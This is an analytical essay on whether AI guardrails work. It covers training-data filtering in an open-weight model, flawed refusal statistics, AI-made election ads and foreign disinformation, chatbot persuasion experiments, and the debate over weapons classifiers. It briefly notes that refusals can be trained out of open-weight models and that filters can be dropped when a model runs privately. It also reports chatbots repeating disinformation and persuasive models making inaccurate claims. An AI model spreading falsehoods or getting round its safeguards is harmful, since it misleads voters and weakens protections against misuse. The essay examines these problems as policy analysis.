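Refusals are weak protection for an open-weight model because someone can train them away. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training text before training begins. Someone who later removes the refusals will then get less dangerous information from the model. To restore what is missing, they would have to train the model on the subject, which takes more data and skill than training it to stop refusing.

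Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026, by removing cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%.

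The filtered model failed about twice as many tasks, 19.0% compared with 9.5%. It still succeeded at about four out of five and did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of the dangerous ability but did not reverse it. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because a model that writes good code has learned much of what it needs to find flaws in code.

Moonshot's stated aim, to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", was also modest. A dangerous model can meet that standard if some other model is at least as capable, and the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

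It is unclear how well the method would work for chemical weapons, since the results AsiaOne reports concern only hacking. Explicit weapons instructions make up a tiny part of any training set, and a developer could remove them without much loss. But the underlying chemistry appears in textbooks, patents and safety manuals, and a model that had learned none of it would be useless to farmers, pharmacists and poison centres. If the developer leaves that chemistry in, a capable model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

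A model can also get information after training, and filtering the training data doesn't block it. K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books, and many chatbots can search the web. A hosted chatbot can have a second filter for this material, but someone who runs the model privately can leave it out.

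## Judging whether the guardrails reduce harm

If ChatGPT refuses a request and the user gets the same help from a downloaded model ten minutes later, the refusal has worked as designed but prevented nothing. Judging a guardrail therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe and providers' published figures don't measure.

Most of those figures count blocked requests or banned accounts. Such a count can rise because more people are misusing the product, because the filter has become stricter, or because one person keeps opening new accounts. A filter that wrongly blocks thousands of harmless chemistry questions would also produce a high count.

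Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 people who ask about toxic chemicals, 990 of whom have ordinary reasons. Of the other ten, eight find the same help in a textbook or an open-weight model, and two give up. If one in ten of those who give up would otherwise have carried out an attack, the filter prevents 0.2 attacks on average. That may well justify 990 needless refusals, but the provider can't calculate the benefit from the number of people blocked alone. It would also have to know how many of them had bad intentions, how many of those found help elsewhere, and how many of the rest would have carried out an attack.

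The count also leaves out people who never asked because they expected a refusal or feared being reported to the police, so it can understate the guardrails' benefit as well as overstate it.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 US election, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts spending for the midterms at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Groups affiliated with Republicans were behind 90% of the ads.

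The $187 million was spent on showing the ads, so it doesn't measure how deceptive they were. An ad may have used AI to imitate a candidate or only to generate a stock shot of a handshake. The total is also uncertain, because AI is often hard to spot. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having its own staff look for signs of AI. The group calls its totals an undercount.

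By 11 October the group had found 220 such videos, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose the use of AI. The true share without disclosure is probably higher, because a search for disclaimers finds the labelled ads most easily.

Leaving out the label was often legal. No federal rule requires one. More than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political ads by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide, but the most common kind of law requires labels only on deepfakes. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact found that by late June, one group's AI-made ads in the state's Senate race had already appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times.

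Chatbot providers' rules would apply very differently to these ads. In an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in that race, an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Anthropic forbids content that falsely appears to come from a candidate. OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness in ways that could confuse viewers about what is real, although a campaign might argue that the crayon makes the satire obvious. An artificial handshake in an otherwise honest ad breaks neither rule, but OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages would still cover it.

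It is unclear how much of this material came from mass-market chatbots, because Wesleyan's totals don't separate the ads by tool. Claude doesn't generate images, and campaigns can buy specialised video tools, though a chatbot may have written some of the scripts. The $187 million is therefore evidence of how quickly campaigns adopted AI, but almost no evidence of whether the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini worked.

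The election result also doesn't show whether the ads worked. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*, but without the mostly Republican AI ads, Republicans might have lost more seats, or fewer. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire, partly because Americans don't trust AI.

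### Foreign operations since 2024

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, two fake videos about Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, appeared online, including one that falsely accused him of misconduct. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for filming actors and using AI to swap their faces. One video reached about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). X suspended the account that first posted the videos and one of the large accounts that spread the claim. Face-swapping takes video software, so a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude would probably have made little difference.

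Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the Talarico video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asks whether a story is true breaks no usage policy and needs no jailbreak, so bans and trained refusals don't address this failure. Fixing it calls for better sources and more careful answers.

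Foreign operators also use mass-market chatbots. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in October that US adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, but that it wasn't clear whether they were doing so for the midterms. A refusal may do little to hinder such operators, because in the operations OpenAI exposed, a post's reach seemed to depend more on the account that posted it than on the AI-written text.

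Propaganda can also matter without changing anyone's mind. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of the researchers behind a study of this effect in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study tracked 11 stories that Storm-1516 had invented about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used alongside the president's name, such as "Cartier". The researchers counted how often the word and the name appeared together on X before and after the story came out.

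In the following week, the average story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy, presumably including posts that mocked or debunked it. Darren Linvill, a co-author, argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing what they think, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. A study that measured only votes would miss this harm.

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), published nine days after the midterms, also reports that experts think the real harm may have been deeper divisions and lost trust. That early judgment is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of how many votes changed.

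An official judgment may take much longer. US intelligence agencies finished their assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, and it was still classified in September 2026. In *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, Matishak (2026) cites people familiar with the assessment who said that no foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. US officials often use "interference" only for attacks on voting itself, so this finding doesn't rule out that propaganda changed some votes.

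### What the persuasion experiments found

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot and which side it argues for. Two large studies of this kind appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential vote. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points.

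The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. Some of the supposed facts were wrong. In all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 percentage points on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

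These results show a limit of rules that forbid only deception. A campaign could run a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI, names its sponsor and makes only true claims, and still change voters' minds. Anthropic's policy appears to allow this, while OpenAI forbids campaign chatbots that talk to the public. This is a gap in Anthropic's policy only if honest persuasion by a machine is harmful. Campaigns exist to persuade people, and a voter who learns a relevant fact from a chatbot may be better off.

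A rule against false claims should still do some good, since the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. The weak effect of tailoring makes Anthropic's decision to drop its ban on targeting look less risky. But the experiments don't address other reasons to restrict targeting, such as privacy or the danger that a campaign will tell different voters contradictory things.

The effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Suppose a campaign gets 1% of its opponent's supporters to talk to its chatbot, and each of them moves 4 points. The average shift among all the opponent's supporters is only 0.04 points. A video ad that has a quarter of the effect per person but reaches half of the opponent's supporters moves the average by 0.5 points, more than 12 times as much. Persuasive chatbots would matter much more if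 people consulted them about politics on their own initiative, as many already do.

### Whether chatbots have contributed to chemical attacks

The best-known attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot involved explosives. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given publicly available information and warned against harmful activities. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said records from an AI chat application showed him researching explosives.

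Neither case shows what the attacker would have done without the chatbot. The Las Vegas attacker could have found similar information with a search engine, so a refusal might only have delayed the attack.

No chemical attack that depended on a chatbot's help appears to be publicly documented. Some cases may remain unknown, because police don't always recover a suspect's conversations and prosecutors may keep evidence sealed.

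Even a complete record of chemical attacks would be weak evidence about whether the guardrails work, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose that small groups would carry out one serious attack every ten years without guardrails, and that guardrails halve this rate. The chance of a decade without an attack is then about 61% with the guardrails (e^−0.5) and 37% without them (e^−1). Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the view that the guardrails work by only about 1.6 to 1, and it would take about 60 such years to reach 20 to 1.

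The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on AI in 2025. The OPCW is interested in AI both as a possible danger and as a tool for its own work. Its attention is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how much a chatbot adds to that risk.

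### Materials and practical skill

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to making a chemical weapon. An attacker also needs controlled materials, equipment and practical skill, and mistakes can injure the attacker or attract the police. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands in its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway. It had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own production plant, but had struggled to produce the agent on the scale it wanted. A lone attacker with a chatbot would have far fewer resources.

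The Chemical Weapons Convention also focuses mainly on materials and facilities. Governments declare certain chemicals and plants, and the OPCW inspects them. If materials are the main obstacle, better checks on suspicious purchases may prevent more attacks than another classifier would. These checks also apply to people who use open-weight models.

The counterargument is that models can now help with practical problems as well as textbook facts. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which asks about difficult laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. This is more relevant to chemistry, but it is the company's judgment and not a measured result.

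Good answers from a chatbot may still not lead to success in the laboratory, as the biology trial with novices suggested. Even a better model can't provide the materials or give someone the manual skill.

But a chatbot can matter even if it doesn't remove the main obstacle. Suppose a project has five difficult steps and an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If a chatbot raises the chance to 60% on two steps and doesn't affect the other three, the overall chance rises to about 0.97%. Each attacker will still almost certainly fail, as the sceptics expect, but across many attackers the expected number of successes is four times as high.

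This depends on the attacker having some chance at every step. If someone can't get an essential material, their chance of success is zero however good the chatbot is. Controls on materials and guardrails on information therefore work better together, since each makes an attacker less likely to complete the project.

### Are the safeguards security theatre?

The best-known criticism of weapons filters concerns nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear questions, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The company reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

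Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's effort security theatre, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). Khlaaf argues that a model that didn't learn sensitive nuclear information from its training data will do badly when government experts test it, however good or bad their questions are. Poor results therefore don't show that the experts covered the dangerous subjects. Khlaaf considers such an inconclusive result, combined with common nuclear knowledge, quite inadequate as the basis for a classifier.

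This is a strong objection to treating the 96% as evidence of safety. A classifier can recognise questions about nuclear weapons very accurately even if the model it guards has no dangerous information to give. The figure measures how well the filter sorts text, so it can't show that the filter prevents anyone from building a bomb.

Anthropic replied that much of its safety work involves building systems for future risks. This is the defenders' best answer, because if a company waits for proof of danger, that proof may be an attack. Filters also take time to develop, so a company would be reckless to start only after releasing a model that needs one.

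The criticism only partly applies to chemical weapons. Governments keep important details of nuclear weapons secret, and the necessary nuclear material is extremely hard to get. But much of the chemistry relevant to chemical weapons has been public for decades, so chatbots have probably learned some of it. This weakens Khlaaf's point about missing training data, though it strengthens another objection, that a filter may withhold information a determined person could find in a library.

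Defenders can treat the filter as insurance, which may be worth buying even if disaster is unlikely. In the earlier invented example of a service with a billion exchanges a day, false alarms took up about 41,700 hours of users' time a day, or 15 million hours a year. At $30 an hour, that is roughly $460 million a year. If an attack would cause $10 billion in harm, the filter would have to prevent one about every 22 years to justify this cost.

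That seems a lot to expect from a filter on one service. But if users lose only 30 seconds per false alarm instead of five minutes, preventing one attack every 220 years would be enough. The calculation leaves out the research that chemists abandon after a refusal, the attackers who switch to another model, and any benefit from catching a dangerous user early. A provider could improve the estimate by measuring how much time blocked users lose and whether they eventually get an answer elsewhere.

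It makes sense to run a filter as a precaution, but not to advertise it as proof that a chatbot is safe. If lawmakers believed that claim and relaxed controls on dangerous chemicals, the filter could leave the public less safe than before.
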